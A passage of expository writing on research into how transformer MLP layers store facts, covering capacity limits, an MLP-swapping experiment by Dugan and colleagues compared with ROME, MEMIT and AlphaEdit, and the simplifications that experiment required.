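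An MLP also needs more parameters to store the same number of facts when the output vectors for their values are close together. A measure of this closeness predicted capacity with $R^2$ above 0.97, both in constructed MLPs and in ones trained by gradient descent. Spacing the vectors apart lets an MLP store more facts but makes it harder for a transformer to learn to use the MLP.

Dugan and colleagues also have a kind of evidence for storage that swaps and edits lack. In a one-layer transformer, they replaced a trained MLP with another that held different facts, and the model gave the new facts without further training. Since replacing the MLP's weights changed the facts, the facts were stored in those weights. The loss on unrelated tokens changed by less than 3%. When 10% of the facts had to change, replacing the MLP scored twice as high as ROME, MEMIT and a newer editor, AlphaEdit.

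To get this result, they had to remove the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the MLP, and hold parts of the attention module fixed so that it couldn't store the facts instead. Ordinary language models have residual connections, attention modules that can store facts, and dozens of other layers.
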